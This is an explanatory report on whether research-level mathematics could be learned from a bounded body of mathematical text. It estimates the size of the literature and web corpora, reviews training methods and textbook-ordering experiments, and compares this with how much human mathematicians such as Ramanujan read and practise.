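# Can research-level mathematics be learned from text alone, and how much data and compute would it take?

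## What the question asks

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. In 2025 they reached gold-medal scores in the leading mathematics competition for school pupils, and by the summer of 2026 they were solving problems on which professional mathematicians had made no progress for a decade or more. The companies that develop them train them on a mix of web pages, computer code, worked examples that they pay experts to write, the output of earlier models, and long runs of automated practice. Mathematicians' papers, textbooks and lecture notes are only part of this mix, and nobody is known to have trained a model of the largest size on that part alone.

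It is an open question whether a system could learn to do mathematics at the level of an expert researcher from a limited body of mathematical writing, and how much text, practice, computation and energy that would take. The answer depends largely on what "text alone" permits and which parts of a mathematician's work the system must do.

Mathematics suits the question better than most subjects because so much of it can be written down. A published proof is itself the evidence for its theorem, so a reader with enough background can judge it without a laboratory, whereas a biology paper reports on cells that the reader cannot examine. Mathematics also offers a clear test of success. Hilton (2025) points out in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* that people can design problems with a unique correct answer, and that a fully formal proof is either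 valid or invalid. Board games and video games also have clear tests of success, and Hilton adds that researchers needed relatively little effort to build programs that beat every human player at them.

### How a language model learns

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts them to useful values. A program cuts the training text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word, in English. A token often covers less text in mathematical notation, because a single symbol can take up one or more tokens.

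The model then takes a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that does follow. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The program shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this across the whole body of text. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, said in Liron's *interview with steven byrnes on his mainline takeoff* that models usually train on "tens of thousands of lifetimes worth of data".

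A model can predict many tokens without much understanding. After "Let *p* be an odd prime; then *p* − 1 is", the word "even" is an easy guess for any model with some school mathematics in its training text. But to reliably predict the next line of an unfamiliar proof, a model would need to understand the argument or do something equivalent. Much of the dispute is about how close ordinary pretraining gets to that ability.

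Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications, on decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP over the whole training run. (Chip makers use a similar abbreviation for operations per second, which is a speed.) A developer who has run out of new mathematical text can still use more compute by training on the same text again, since a second pass over a book takes as many FLOP as the first.

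Pretraining rewards a model for writing like a human, and a false proof can look very much like a true one. Later stages of training deal with this in different ways. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical manual on those stages, distinguishes three methods. The first is imitation of good examples, which teaches a model the form of an answer. The second is tuning against a learned judge of what people prefer. The third is practice in which a program marks the work. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and a plainer name is checked practice.

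In checked practice the model receives a problem and writes many attempts at it. Each attempt usually includes a reasoning trace, the written-out working, false starts included, that comes before the answer. A checker scores every attempt, often with a 1 for a pass and a 0 for a failure. In the commonest methods the training program then makes the tokens of the better-than-average attempts more probable and those of the worse ones less so. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the objective as a formula, which amounts to making this quantity as large as possible:

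average of verify(*y*, *y\**) − β × *D*

Here *y* is the model's attempt, *y\** is the reference answer, and verify is the checker's score. *D* measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier copy of itself, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The model doesn't need human-written solutions to copy. But if every attempt at a problem fails, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from it. Verma calls this the cold-start problem, and it means that the training only works if the model already succeeds occasionally.

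It also needs a checker, which is harder to get for proofs than for sums. When a question has a known final answer, a program can check a proposed answer against it. For a long written proof, as *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) observes, no such score is immediately available, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may share almost no lines.

Lean offers a way round this. It is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so exactly that a computer can check every step against the definitions, the axioms and the results already established. A Lean proof that seven is bigger than three might use the facts that seven is bigger than five and that five is bigger than three, together with the general rule for chaining such comparisons. If any of these is missing, Lean rejects the proof. However, Lean only certifies the formal statement. A person or program has to translate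 the original question into that form, and a careless translation can result in a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

A model can also learn from another model through distillation, in which developers train a student on the output of a teacher, usually a stronger system. Training the student this way can take very little compute. In one form of distillation, the teacher grades the student's own attempts token by token. Verma cites a report by the team behind the Qwen models that this method reached a leading mathematics score with about a tenth of the compute that reinforcement learning took. That figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

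### Three readings of "text alone"

The strictest reading is *prediction only*, in which the system trains only by predicting the next token in human-written mathematics. The text could include textbooks, papers, solved exercises and Lean proofs, as long as people wrote them. The system may go over the text many times, and it may write out long working when later given a problem, but it never trains on that working.

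A looser reading is *prediction and practice*. The only outside material is the same bounded corpus, a fixed, stated body of text, but the system may also generate problems, attempt them, and train on the attempts that a checker has scored. The resulting text is synthetic data, meaning text written by a model or program rather than a person. *How could a Superhuman AI mathematician come about?*, an undated Princeton talk abstract, raises the possibility that systems could surpass the experts behind their training data in roughly this way, through synthetic data, reinforcement learning and formal checking.

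Programs can generate problems as well as grade answers. *RLVE* (2025) describes training environments with three parts: a question template, a generator that fills it in with new details, and a verifier that scores the reply. One such environment could generate endless Sudoku puzzles. Its verifier would check whether a completed grid obeys the rules, so it could work without a stored solution and accept any valid answer to a puzzle that has several.

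People write the generator and the checker, so both carry some knowledge from outside the corpus. Lean's rules of inference were devised by people, and a good generator reflects somebody's idea of what is worth practising. But a checker returns only a pass or a fail for each attempt, which is far less information than a worked solution would provide. It seems fairest to treat the checker as equipment and to count any bank of human-written problems as text.

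The third reading, *open supply*, also allows general web text, training examples commissioned from experts, and the output of other models. The leading commercial systems learn this way. Their results show what current methods can do with everything available, but not how much of it was needed to learn the mathematics.

In this report, text written by a model that trained on data outside the corpus counts as outside data. Suppose a team trains a small model on a billion tokens of worked solutions written by a large commercial system. The small model's success would not show that a billion tokens are enough, because the solutions draw on what the large system learned from far more data. The same doubt arises, in a weaker form, when an outside model grades the small model's attempts, since its grades also depend on its training data.

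Bounded corpora exist at a modest level of mathematics. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) filtered a collection of educational web text down to the American primary-school curriculum, keeping 88 billion tokens, or about 66 billion words. They trained models from scratch on this text and matching models on unfiltered text for comparison. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment with the research literature and a model of the largest size.

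### Four levels of skill

"Doing mathematics" covers different kinds of work. Competition problems are short and self-contained, and their setters know the answers. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, the school competition in which AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025, contestants have four and a half hours for three problems. Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician quoted in Willison (2025), estimated in July 2025 that high-quality research takes months or years. He listed long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data among the likely obstacles for AI. Later results have made some of his caution outdated, but competition problems and research are still different kinds of task.

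*Research questions with known answers* come closer to a mathematician's daily work. Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* describes how one group made a set of them. Each mathematician took a lemma, a smaller result used to prove a bigger one, from a paper that was about to appear, and posed it to language models before putting the paper online. The proof therefore could not have been in the models' training text. The test is still easier than it may look, because somebody had already found that the lemma was true, provable with existing tools, and worth having.

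With *open problems posed by others*, nobody knows in advance whether a proof is within reach. Around the start of August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems that, in its words, "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In one of them, every pair of points is joined by a line in one of *k* colours, and the problem is to find the smallest number of points that guarantees a triangle with all three sides the same colour. With two colours the answer is six. OpenAI's model proved that the number grows faster than exponentially as *k* increases, a result that the mathematician Timothy Gowers had not necessarily expected to see in a lifetime. Human mathematicians had still chosen the problem and established that it mattered.

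The remaining level is *choosing questions and building theory*, which means deciding what is worth proving, finding the right definitions, and seeing that two subjects are really one. A reply to Hilton's essay argues that the real bottleneck is "what do you want to prove?" rather than "can you prove x?", and that this seems much harder to verify formally. Lean can certify a proof, but it can't measure whether the theorem is worth caring about. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) called the ten solutions extraordinarily impressive but doubted that language models were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because their speed would then already have produced far more results. Gowers wrote this in early August 2026 and fully expected it to change quickly.

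The levels differ in who supplies the question and how much anyone knows about the answer. They are only a rough guide to difficulty, since some open problems are open because few people have tried them, and a hard Olympiad problem can defeat a professional. Research-level here means work that professional mathematicians would publish. This excludes competition problems, however hard, and ranges from technical lemmas to new theories. A training method might be enough to prove a technical lemma but far from enough to develop a new theory.

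### The main answers

Several views of what it would take recur in the debate. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2025), in *Learning the Mathematical Process*, holds that the mathematical literature rarely records the thinking and false steps that led to a proof. Hilton argues that a fixed collection of human work cannot take a system beyond human ability, but that generated problems with reliable checking plausibly could. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, attributes the success of current systems chiefly to more and better data, in far larger quantities than a person takes in.

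In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts that a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the brain's, will reach human-level AI with a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. Byrnes also wrote, in a comment on *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap 1* (2026), that the brain has much higher sample efficiency than existing deep-learning algorithms, meaning that it gains more skill from the same amount of outside data. The post itself argues that most of this apparent gap disappears on closer inspection.

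## What the mathematical literature contains and leaves out

How much a learner could learn from mathematical text depends partly on how much of it exists. Nobody has counted the tokens in the whole literature, but library catalogues allow a rough estimate, which is the number of papers and books times the average number of pages in each times the average number of tokens per page.

### The size of the literature

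The number of tokens per page is the least certain of these figures. A printed page of mathematics holds perhaps 400 words, which would be a little over 500 tokens in plain English. But mathematicians write their papers in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which formulas take far more characters than in print. The symbol ℝ, for the real numbers, takes ten characters. A reasonable estimate is 1,000 tokens per page, though the true average could be a third lower or 50% higher.

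Many mathematicians post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before a journal publishes them. Alexander, Leonen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems*, put the number of mathematics papers there at more than 690,000. For the length of an article, Rehmann (2012), in *The Digital Mathematics Library, its Actual State, and its Possible Future Developments*, used an average of about 20 pages. That gives:

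690,000 papers × 20 pages × 1,000 tokens ≈ 14 billion tokens

This estimate may be too high. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) lists a collection of arXiv papers from across the sciences at 22.2 billion tokens. Mathematics makes up a little under a quarter of arXiv, which held 2,980,812 papers in March 2026 (*Monthly Submissions*, 2026), so a proportional share of that collection would be only about 5 billion tokens. The collection lacks the newest papers, and mathematics papers may be longer than average, but the comparison suggests that the estimate could be off by up to a factor of two or three. Mathematicians also add more papers to arXiv each year. They posted 39,999 in 2023 (*Article statistics for 2023*) and 43,442 in 2024 (*Article statistics for 2024*). At the rates used in the estimate, the 2024 papers amount to nearly a billion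 tokens.

For the rest of the literature, the best guide is zbMATH Open, a catalogue that covers mathematics from the eighteenth century onwards. Schlitzer (2025), in *zbMATH Open*, gives its size as around 5 million entries, including some 200,000 books. If a book averages 300 pages, which is another assumption, the sums are:

4.8 million articles × 20 pages × 1,000 tokens = 96 billion tokens

200,000 books × 300 pages × 1,000 tokens = 60 billion tokens

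The total is about 156 billion tokens on 156 million pages. It already includes the journal versions of many arXiv papers, so adding the 14 billion would count those papers twice. It includes a good deal of applied work too, because the catalogue covers the applications of mathematics as well as its branches (*An Overview of zbMATH Open Digital Library*, 2024).

Other page counts are lower. Rehmann estimated 72 million pages, based on 3.6 million items of 20 pages each. *Transforming Scanned zbMATH Volumes to LaTeX* (Beck, Beckenbach et al., 2020) cites a 2018 estimate of more than 120 million. The three counts imply between 70 and 160 billion tokens, and 100 billion is a reasonable estimate. The part that universities teach is far smaller. Two thousand textbooks of 300 pages each come to 600 million tokens.

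Much of this text is not in a form that a language model can learn from. Beck and colleagues report that about 60% of the pages existed in some digital form, mostly as scanned images, and that less than 3% were available as LaTeX. The arXiv estimate above comes to 14 million pages, more than a tenth of 120 million, so either the LaTeX share has risen sharply or the old figure was too low. Converting a scan is risky because one wrong symbol can change a theorem. Beck and colleagues compared two conversion programs and a human typist on a scanned review of a paper by Paul Erdős. One program read an equals sign as an arrow and garbled several subscripts. The typist copied "degree ≤ *l*" as "degree ≤ 1", which turned a statement about a broad class of algebraic numbers into a much weaker one about fractions. Conversion has improved since then, and one of the two programs has turned about 99%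 of zbMATH's old scanned pages into usable LaTeX.

### Web collections and formal proofs

Developers of language models have gathered most of their openly available mathematics from the web instead. The largest open collection in English in 2025 was *MegaMath*, which Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) built mainly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained a small program to recognize mathematical pages, ran it over 99 snapshots of the archive, and took care to preserve the equations, which ordinary text extractors often throw away.

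MegaMath's reported size is 371.6 billion tokens, more than twice the highest estimate for the published literature. About 264 billion of these are web pages and 28 billion are computer code related to mathematics. Language models produced another 64.5 billion synthetic tokens by rewriting questions and answers found on web pages, translating code into Python, and generating passages that mix text with code. The remaining 15 billion are a high-quality selection of the same web pages, which a language model cleaned up and reorganized, so the total counts some material twice. At most 292 billion tokens are therefore human writing in roughly its original form.

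Even that part repeats itself. Zhou and colleagues removed near-copies by estimating how much of the wording two documents share. If *S* is the shared fraction, their program flags the pair as possible duplicates with probability

*P* = 1 − (1 − *S*¹⁰)¹¹

*P* is about 0.99 for two pages that overlap by 90% and about 0.01 for two that overlap by half. A thousand pages that each explain the quadratic formula in different words would all survive this test, so the token count is a poor measure of how much distinct mathematics the collection holds.

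Other collections overlap with MegaMath and with each other because most of them draw on the same web archive. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025) describes a collection of 133 billion tokens. *Optimal Sparsity* lists OpenWebMath at 13.4 billion tokens, FineMath-4+ at 10.3 billion, and three other sets, marked as synthetic, at about 16 billion in total.

Textbooks are scarce in these open collections. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an open model whose training text includes only the textbook section of MathPile, a set of 9.5 billion tokens. The other sections were left out because they were too similar to text already taken from MegaMath. The textbook section had about 4,000 documents but only 42 million tokens, which is roughly ten pages per document, or the text of about 140 full-length textbooks in total.

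Formal mathematics is scarcer still. Alexander and colleagues count more than 230,000 theorems in Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics in Lean. If each takes 200 to 400 tokens with its proof and definitions, which is only a guess, the library comes to between 50 and 100 million tokens, most of it written by human volunteers. Alexander and colleagues also extracted 9.2 million theorems, lemmas, propositions and corollaries from ordinary papers, nearly all on arXiv, which is about forty times the number of theorems in Mathlib. In *Matlas*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2026) found 8.07 million statements in 435,000 journal papers and 1,900 textbooks.

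| Body of text | Tokens | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 0.05–0.1 billion (rough guess) | Formal proofs, mostly human-written |
| 2,000 textbooks | 0.6 billion (estimate) | Human-written teaching material |
| OpenWebMath | 13.4 billion | Web pages |
| arXiv mathematics | 5–14 billion (estimate) | Human-written research papers |
| All published mathematics | 70–160 billion (estimate) | Papers and books, many only as scans |
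| Nemotron-CC-Math | 133 billion | Web pages |
| MegaMath | 371.6 billion | 264 billion web, 28 billion code, 80 billion rewritten or generated by models |

Large general-purpose models train on tens of trillions of tokens. In a run of 30 trillion, 100 billion tokens of published mathematics would be a third of one percent. Some specialized models also train on much more mathematical text than the literature contains. Zhou and colleagues cite a trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math. Mathematicians have published far less than that, so most of it must be web text, repetition or machine-written material.

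A bounded corpus of real mathematics would thus be small by industry standards, about the size of the 88 billion tokens that Li and colleagues gathered on the primary-school curriculum alone.

### What the papers leave out

Published mathematics also omits much of the work behind it. Fortnow's *Learning the Mathematical Process* (December 2025) describes spending weeks on a proof and then writing up only the last day's work. The web has plenty of text and video about solving competition problems, but research papers usually contain only theorems, proofs and perhaps a little intuition.

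Fortnow then imagines putting a camera on every mathematician to record each conversation and page of notes, especially the ideas that failed. Fortnow suspects that even this would not be enough, because most breakthroughs happen inside someone's head, and mathematicians who are asked how they found a clever idea can rarely explain it. Machines might instead have to learn as graduate students do, by failing many times themselves.

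This argument combines two losses that need different remedies. Mathematicians could have kept records of their failed attempts but usually didn't. Better record-keeping would fix that, but it wouldn't recover thinking that they can't put into words.

Some people have proposed or made fuller records of how mathematicians work. One reader of Fortnow's post recalled that the mathematician Terence Tao had several times called for a database of mathematicians' failed attempts, which could be used to train AI for research. Another pointed out that Gowers has posted videos of himself solving problems. A third saw a difficulty with any such database, because correct examples have consistent features that a model can learn, while there are practically endless ways to be wrong. A useful archive would therefore need failures that a competent person found tempting, along with the reason each one failed,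 since arbitrary wrong proofs would teach much less.

In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the geometer William Thurston argued that much of what mathematicians know is held in their minds and in the habits of small communities, and is best passed on in person. A specialist talking to another at a blackboard can draw pictures, gesture and stop when the listener looks puzzled, and so can explain in minutes an idea that takes far longer to get from a paper. With a paper, the writer has to translate the idea into symbols and logic, and the reader has to translate it back.

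In an interview with the research group Epoch AI, Litt similarly says that a proof often starts from a straightforward idea, but each obstacle requires an ugly workaround, until the finished argument hides the original idea. Litt tells students how to think about a mathematical object but finds that the advice conveys little by itself. The text contains the intuition only in "some very compressed or hinted-at form", and students have to recover it themselves by playing with examples and special cases.

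If Litt is right, each learner rebuilds intuition, using the text for hints and raw material. That counts against the prediction-only reading of "text alone", under which a system never works anything out for itself during training. It is less of a problem for prediction and practice, since a system that can pose itself special cases and check the results can, to some extent, play with a mathematical object. It is harder to say whether current methods of practice are close enough to what Litt's students do, because practice on set problems rewards reaching an answer, and a student getting to know a new object may not have a question yet.

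Another reader of Fortnow's post asked why a machine should need to watch people fail. If people can explore false leads in their heads, a machine might explore its own. AlphaGeometry, a program for olympiad geometry, is a small example. *AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) describes how the program's developers made up for a shortage of human proofs. They had a computer add random points to diagrams, deduce everything that followed, and trace each conclusion back to the shortest set of steps that led to it. The language model then learned from these proofs which extra points to add to a diagram. This worked because the rules of the geometry were simple enough for a program to apply exhaustively, which isn't true of most research mathematics.

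The same reader mentioned mathematicians who proved major results with little formal training, the best known being Srinivasa Ramanujan. They show that knowledge passed on in person is not strictly necessary. But they also filled notebooks with their own calculations, so their success is evidence for learning from text combined with practice, not from reading alone.

Later events have weakened the pessimistic version of Fortnow's argument. When Fortnow wrote, AI had contributed only modestly to new theorems, but within a year models had solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for a decade. Litt, who was still sceptical about creativity when interviewed, already found it "very surprising" that models picked up mathematicians' techniques in training and could apply them. The missing record of failures did not prevent this. But these models also had extensive practice and examples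 commissioned from experts, either of which may have made up for the missing record, so their success doesn't show that the papers contain enough by themselves.

### Getting more out of the text

Some of what a learner needs is in the literature but is hard to interpret or find. Ju and colleagues observe that a single statement is often difficult to interpret in isolation, because it depends on definitions and theorems given elsewhere. Alexander and colleagues cite a study of more than 14,000 preprints withdrawn from arXiv, 2.5% of them because their results were already in the literature. They also asked three mathematicians to describe 111 known results from memory and tested whether search tools could find the results from those descriptions. ChatGPT 5.2 with web search listed the right theorem among its first 20 suggestions for 20% of the descriptions, and Gemini 3 Pro did so for 27%.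 The group's own index, which stores a plain-English summary of every theorem, did so for 45%.

Textbooks are the most carefully organized part of the literature, but the usual training methods discard most of that organization by cutting each book into separate problems and solutions. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (Fang, Hua and colleagues, October 2026) tests the effect of keeping that organization. It converts 2,118 university-level textbooks into TOME-Math, a set of 380,292 questions with proofs that preserves chapter order and each proof's links to the earlier results it uses.

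About 206,000 of the records are theorems with their textbook proofs. The other 174,000 fill in steps that the books skip, often where an author has written "clearly" or "obviously". One example is from graph theory. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and the degree of a point is the number of lines that meet it. A textbook proves that the number of points with odd degree is always even by observing only that the degrees add up to twice the number of lines, so their sum is even. The TOME-Math version adds that points of even degree don't affect whether the sum is odd or even, while each point of odd degree changes that, so the number of points of odd degree must be even.

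Fang and colleagues trained an existing 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, on 171 million tokens of these records. They tested it on 300 exercises, most of them proofs, from books kept out of the training set. The model's success rate rose from 13% to 44%. Across six tests, including this one, the average rose from 29% to 46%. The number of tokens did not decide the outcome. Training on OpenMathInstruct-1, a public set with twice as many tokens, left the average unchanged, while MathInstruct, a set with fewer than half as many, raised it to 41%.

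These gains do not show that textbooks are enough to learn from. The model already had general pretraining, and outside models, mainly from Google and OpenAI, extracted the proofs and wrote the missing steps. An automatic audit confirmed a match with the source for fewer than half of the records. By the standard used here, much of TOME-Math is outside data. Another OpenAI model graded the exercises, and human mathematicians who checked a sample of 600 answers agreed with its grades 86% of the time.

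The experiment on ordering avoids most of these problems, because every version of the model trained on the same records and only their sequence changed. Fang and colleagues ran it in six subjects with 0.75, 1.8 and 2.4 million tokens of training text. They counted an exercise as solved if at least one of 16 attempts was correct. The best schedule followed the order of the chapters and, within each stage, put the filled-in steps before the full proofs:

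| Training text per subject | Shuffled | Textbook order, missing steps first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 million tokens | 41.0% | 45.4% |
| 1.8 million tokens | 42.5% | 49.0% |
| 2.4 million tokens | 43.2% | 50.9% |

The ordered records gave better results at 0.75 million tokens than the shuffled ones did at 2.4 million, so ordering the text helped more than tripling its length. Results were 5.7 to 8.5 percentage points worse with the chapters in reverse order than in forward order. This is good evidence that the order of a textbook carries information that shuffling destroys.

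However, the effect of chapter order may not last as the data grows. On the full set of records, with success measured on single attempts, chapter order alone raised the score on the held-out exercises by only a quarter of a point over shuffling. Most of the benefit came from putting the missing steps first, which added another 3.7 points. The textbooks had left out these steps, and other models had written them.

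In a separate test without training, Fang and colleagues gave the original model extracts from the book that each exercise came from, always of the same total length, after removing anything that overlapped with the answer. The success rate was 13.3% with no extracts, 14.0% with random extracts, 15.5% with extracts chosen by chapter and by the links between results, and 17.4% when the filled-in steps were added to the chosen extracts. With only 300 exercises, differences of a point or two could easily be chance, but the chosen extracts with filled-in steps did better than no extracts in all six subjects.

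Spreading the same 0.75 million tokens over 16 books instead of 8 also raised the share of exercises solved, by 3.3 points on average. Several authors' treatments of a subject seem to help more than longer extracts from fewer authors. This is encouraging for a limited corpus, because the literature contains many explanations of its central results.

Training on one subject also helped with the others. On average, a model trained on a different subject scored 92% as well as one trained on the subject of the test. Models trained on topology or differential geometry did 29% better on probability exercises than the model trained on probability. They can't have learned much probability from topology books, so a small amount of well-organized text probably taught them to write complete proofs using mathematics from pretraining.

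## How much text and practice human mathematicians use

The human brain can reach research level in mathematics with a modest amount of text. Working mathematicians learned their subject from a small part of its literature, despite everything that the literature leaves out. Adding up what a student reads and hears on the way to a doctorate gives a rough estimate of the amount.

### Reading and practice up to the doctorate

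The figures below are assumptions about an ordinary education, not measurements. A page of university mathematics again counts as 1,000 tokens, and a page of a school textbook, which has fewer formulas, as 500. Uninterrupted speech at 150 words a minute comes to about 12,000 tokens an hour. The table uses half that rate, because teachers pause, write on the board and set exercises.

| What the student reads or hears | Assumed amount | Tokens |
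|---|---|---|
| School textbooks | 12 books of 300 pages | 2 million |
| Textbooks and notes for university courses | 40 courses, 250 pages each | 10 million |
| Papers and specialist books for the doctorate | 8,000 pages | 8 million |
| School lessons | 1,800 hours | 11 million |
| University lectures | 1,400 hours | 8 million |
| Seminars and discussions | 800 hours | 5 million |

The total is about 44 million tokens, 20 million of them written. A student might take in anywhere from a third of that to three times as much, or roughly 15 to 130 million tokens. The count includes each page once, although mathematicians often read a difficult page many times.

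By this estimate, someone finishing a doctorate has read roughly one five-thousandth of the 100 billion or so tokens in the published literature. Everything they have read and heard about mathematics would fill about 150 university textbooks of 300 pages each.

Students probably spend more time solving problems than reading. Suppose a student spends 150 hours a year on exercises and homework for 12 years of school, 15 hours a week as an undergraduate for four years of 30 weeks, and 30 hours a week as a doctoral student for four years of 45 weeks. That comes to 9,000 hours, and anything from 5,000 to 15,000 seems plausible. Hardly any of this working is published, but if the student thought at the speed of uninterrupted speech, a full transcript of the 9,000 hours would come to about 110 million tokens, more than twice as much as the student had read and heard.

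### Ramanujan and Carr's *Synopsis*

Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920) came about as close as anyone has to learning research mathematics from a single book. He grew up in southern India and, according to Rao's *Life and work of the Mathemagician Srinivasa Ramanujan*, mastered an advanced trigonometry textbook in his fourth year at high school. Undergraduates who lodged with his family reportedly taught him the basics of the other branches of mathematics. Through them, in 1903, he got a copy of G. S. Carr's *Synopsis*, a summary of undergraduate mathematics by a tutor who prepared students for the Cambridge examinations.

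The book had 1,055 pages, according to Wolfram (2016), in *Who Was Ramanujan?*, or about a million tokens at the usual rate. Rao counts 4,865 formulas in it, with proofs that are abridged or missing. Rao also quotes two of Ramanujan's early biographers, who say that he set out to establish the formulas himself, and that each one was a piece of research because he had no other books to help him.

Berndt reports in *The Editing of Ramanujan's Notebooks* that the notebooks Ramanujan kept from about 1903 to 1914 contain 3,000 to 4,000 theorems and very few hints of proof. Even at three hours a day, he would have practiced for about 12,000 hours over those eleven years, at least as long as an ordinary doctoral student, though he learned from very little text.

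In January 1913 Ramanujan, by then a clerk in Madras, sent some of his results to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy. According to Hardy's obituary, *Srinivasa Ramanujan* (1921), his formal mastery of continued fractions was beyond that of any other mathematician in the world. Yet he had never heard of Cauchy's theorem, a basic result in complex analysis, which extends calculus to numbers that involve the square root of −1. He had only a vague idea of what a proof was and could not coherently explain how he had reached his results.

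Some of those results were false. One concerned how many whole numbers up to a limit *B* are squares or sums of two squares, as 13 is the sum of 4 and 9. Ramanujan found the correct main term, about 0.764 × *B* ÷ √(log *B*), which Edmund Landau had first obtained in 1908. But Ramanujan also gave a more elaborate expression that he believed was far more accurate, and Hardy reports that it was no more accurate than Landau's. Ramanujan made similar mistakes in his work on prime numbers, which Hardy attributed to his ignorance of complex functions.

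Ramanujan's successes and failures suggest what practice can do without a standard of proof. Hardy says that Ramanujan worked largely from numerical examples and used them to discover all his divisibility rules for partitions. A partition is a way of writing a whole number as a sum of whole numbers, and one of the rules is that the number of partitions of 4, 9, 14 and so on is always a multiple of 5. Calculation is a good check on a pattern like that, but a much poorer guide to how the error in an approximation grows as numbers become indefinitely large, which is where Ramanujan made his worst mistakes.

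Hardy asked Ramanujan for proofs in his letters and, after Ramanujan reached Cambridge in 1914, taught him complex functions and the modern theory of primes. Within a few years, Hardy writes, "he knew when he had proved a theorem and when he had not". Hardy also edited all of Ramanujan's manuscripts and completely rewrote the earlier ones, but he claimed no share in the results except where they had collaborated or the papers said so. Books could have provided some of this help. In later lectures Hardy named two textbooks and said that either "would have made a tremendous difference to him", though one had not yet been written when Ramanujan was sixteen.

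A million tokens of mathematics, on top of schooling and ordinary language, were therefore enough for Ramanujan to make original discoveries but not to write reliable proofs. Carr's *Synopsis* may have contributed to this, because someone who learns from bare results has little chance to see what a finished proof looks like. Wolfram notes that Ramanujan's letter to Hardy had much the same terse format as the book. A bounded corpus of textbooks and papers would at least contain plenty of proofs.

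Ramanujan was also one among many millions, and other students used Carr's book without any such effect. Hardy did not believe that Ramanujan had a special secret or thought differently from other mathematicians, but Ramanujan's memory and powers of calculation were very unusual. His case shows how little text can be enough for an exceptional brain, while the estimate of 44 million tokens is a better guide to what researchers normally need.

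### Patel's comparison with language models

In June 2026 Dwarkesh Patel compared human learning with the training of the largest models. A person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, or about 210 million words over 18 years of 16 waking hours a day. Patel rounds this to 200 million tokens, while a frontier model is trained on tens to hundreds of trillions. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has had 50,000 times as much text as the person, and one trained on 200 trillion has had a million times as much.

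*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimates that people encounter between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of twenty, depending on how much others talk to them and how much they read. Even children who encounter the fewest words can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math was trained on a trillion tokens of mathematical text, more than 20,000 times the 44 million estimated above for a human mathematician. Patel observes that a student may try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in checked practice makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. If each attempt uses 10,000 tokens, a thousand attempts at one problem use 10 million, nearly a tenth of all the thinking in the 9,000-hour estimate.

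Patel concludes that evolution probably found good settings and goals for the learning process, and that the learning itself happens within a lifetime. Patel argues that the human genome is too small for evolution to have done the equivalent of pretraining. It holds about 3 gigabytes by Patel's count, only 1 or 2% of which codes for proteins, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes. The genome actually holds about 750 megabytes, since it has 3 billion base pairs at two bits each.

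This answer is especially strong for mathematics, because our ancestors didn't need advanced mathematics to survive. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* similarly notes that the human way of learning evolved for hunting on the savanna, yet also works for string theory. The genome can't contain much mathematics, but it could contain a general head start, such as a tendency to look for simple rules. A small amount of well-chosen design might greatly reduce the data a learner needs.

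Sensory input is another possible explanation. Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood if sights and sounds count as data. But blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, which suggests that intelligence doesn't come from this extra data. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. That figure may be too low for children in signing families, who are surrounded by language all day, but the argument about sensory data doesn't depend on it. One example from mathematics is Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight in infancy and in 1711 became Lucasian Professor at Cambridge, a post Isaac Newton had held.

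Brains are also much larger than models, and larger models learn more from each token. Patel compares the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between brain cells, with about 5 trillion parameters in a frontier model. However, a formula fitted to earlier training runs implies that even unlimited parameters would only cut the data needed for the same performance to about a tenth. If that held for mathematics, a model that needed a trillion tokens would instead need 100 billion. The saving would be valuable because the whole published literature is roughly that size, but 100 billion tokens is still more than 2,000 times what a student takes in.

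### The case that most of the gap is only apparent

Samuel Knoche rejects the comparison in *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, arguing that how fast someone learns depends largely on what they already know. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. A network that starts from random parameters has to learn all this as well as how to drive.

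Knoche's main evidence is an experiment in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey et al., 2018). Participants played a simple game in which they had to reach a key and open a door without touching spikes or angry-looking pink slime. People solve it quickly because they recognize everything on the screen. When the researchers replaced the objects and ladders with plain coloured blocks, players took 4.3 minutes, more than twice as long, and died more often.

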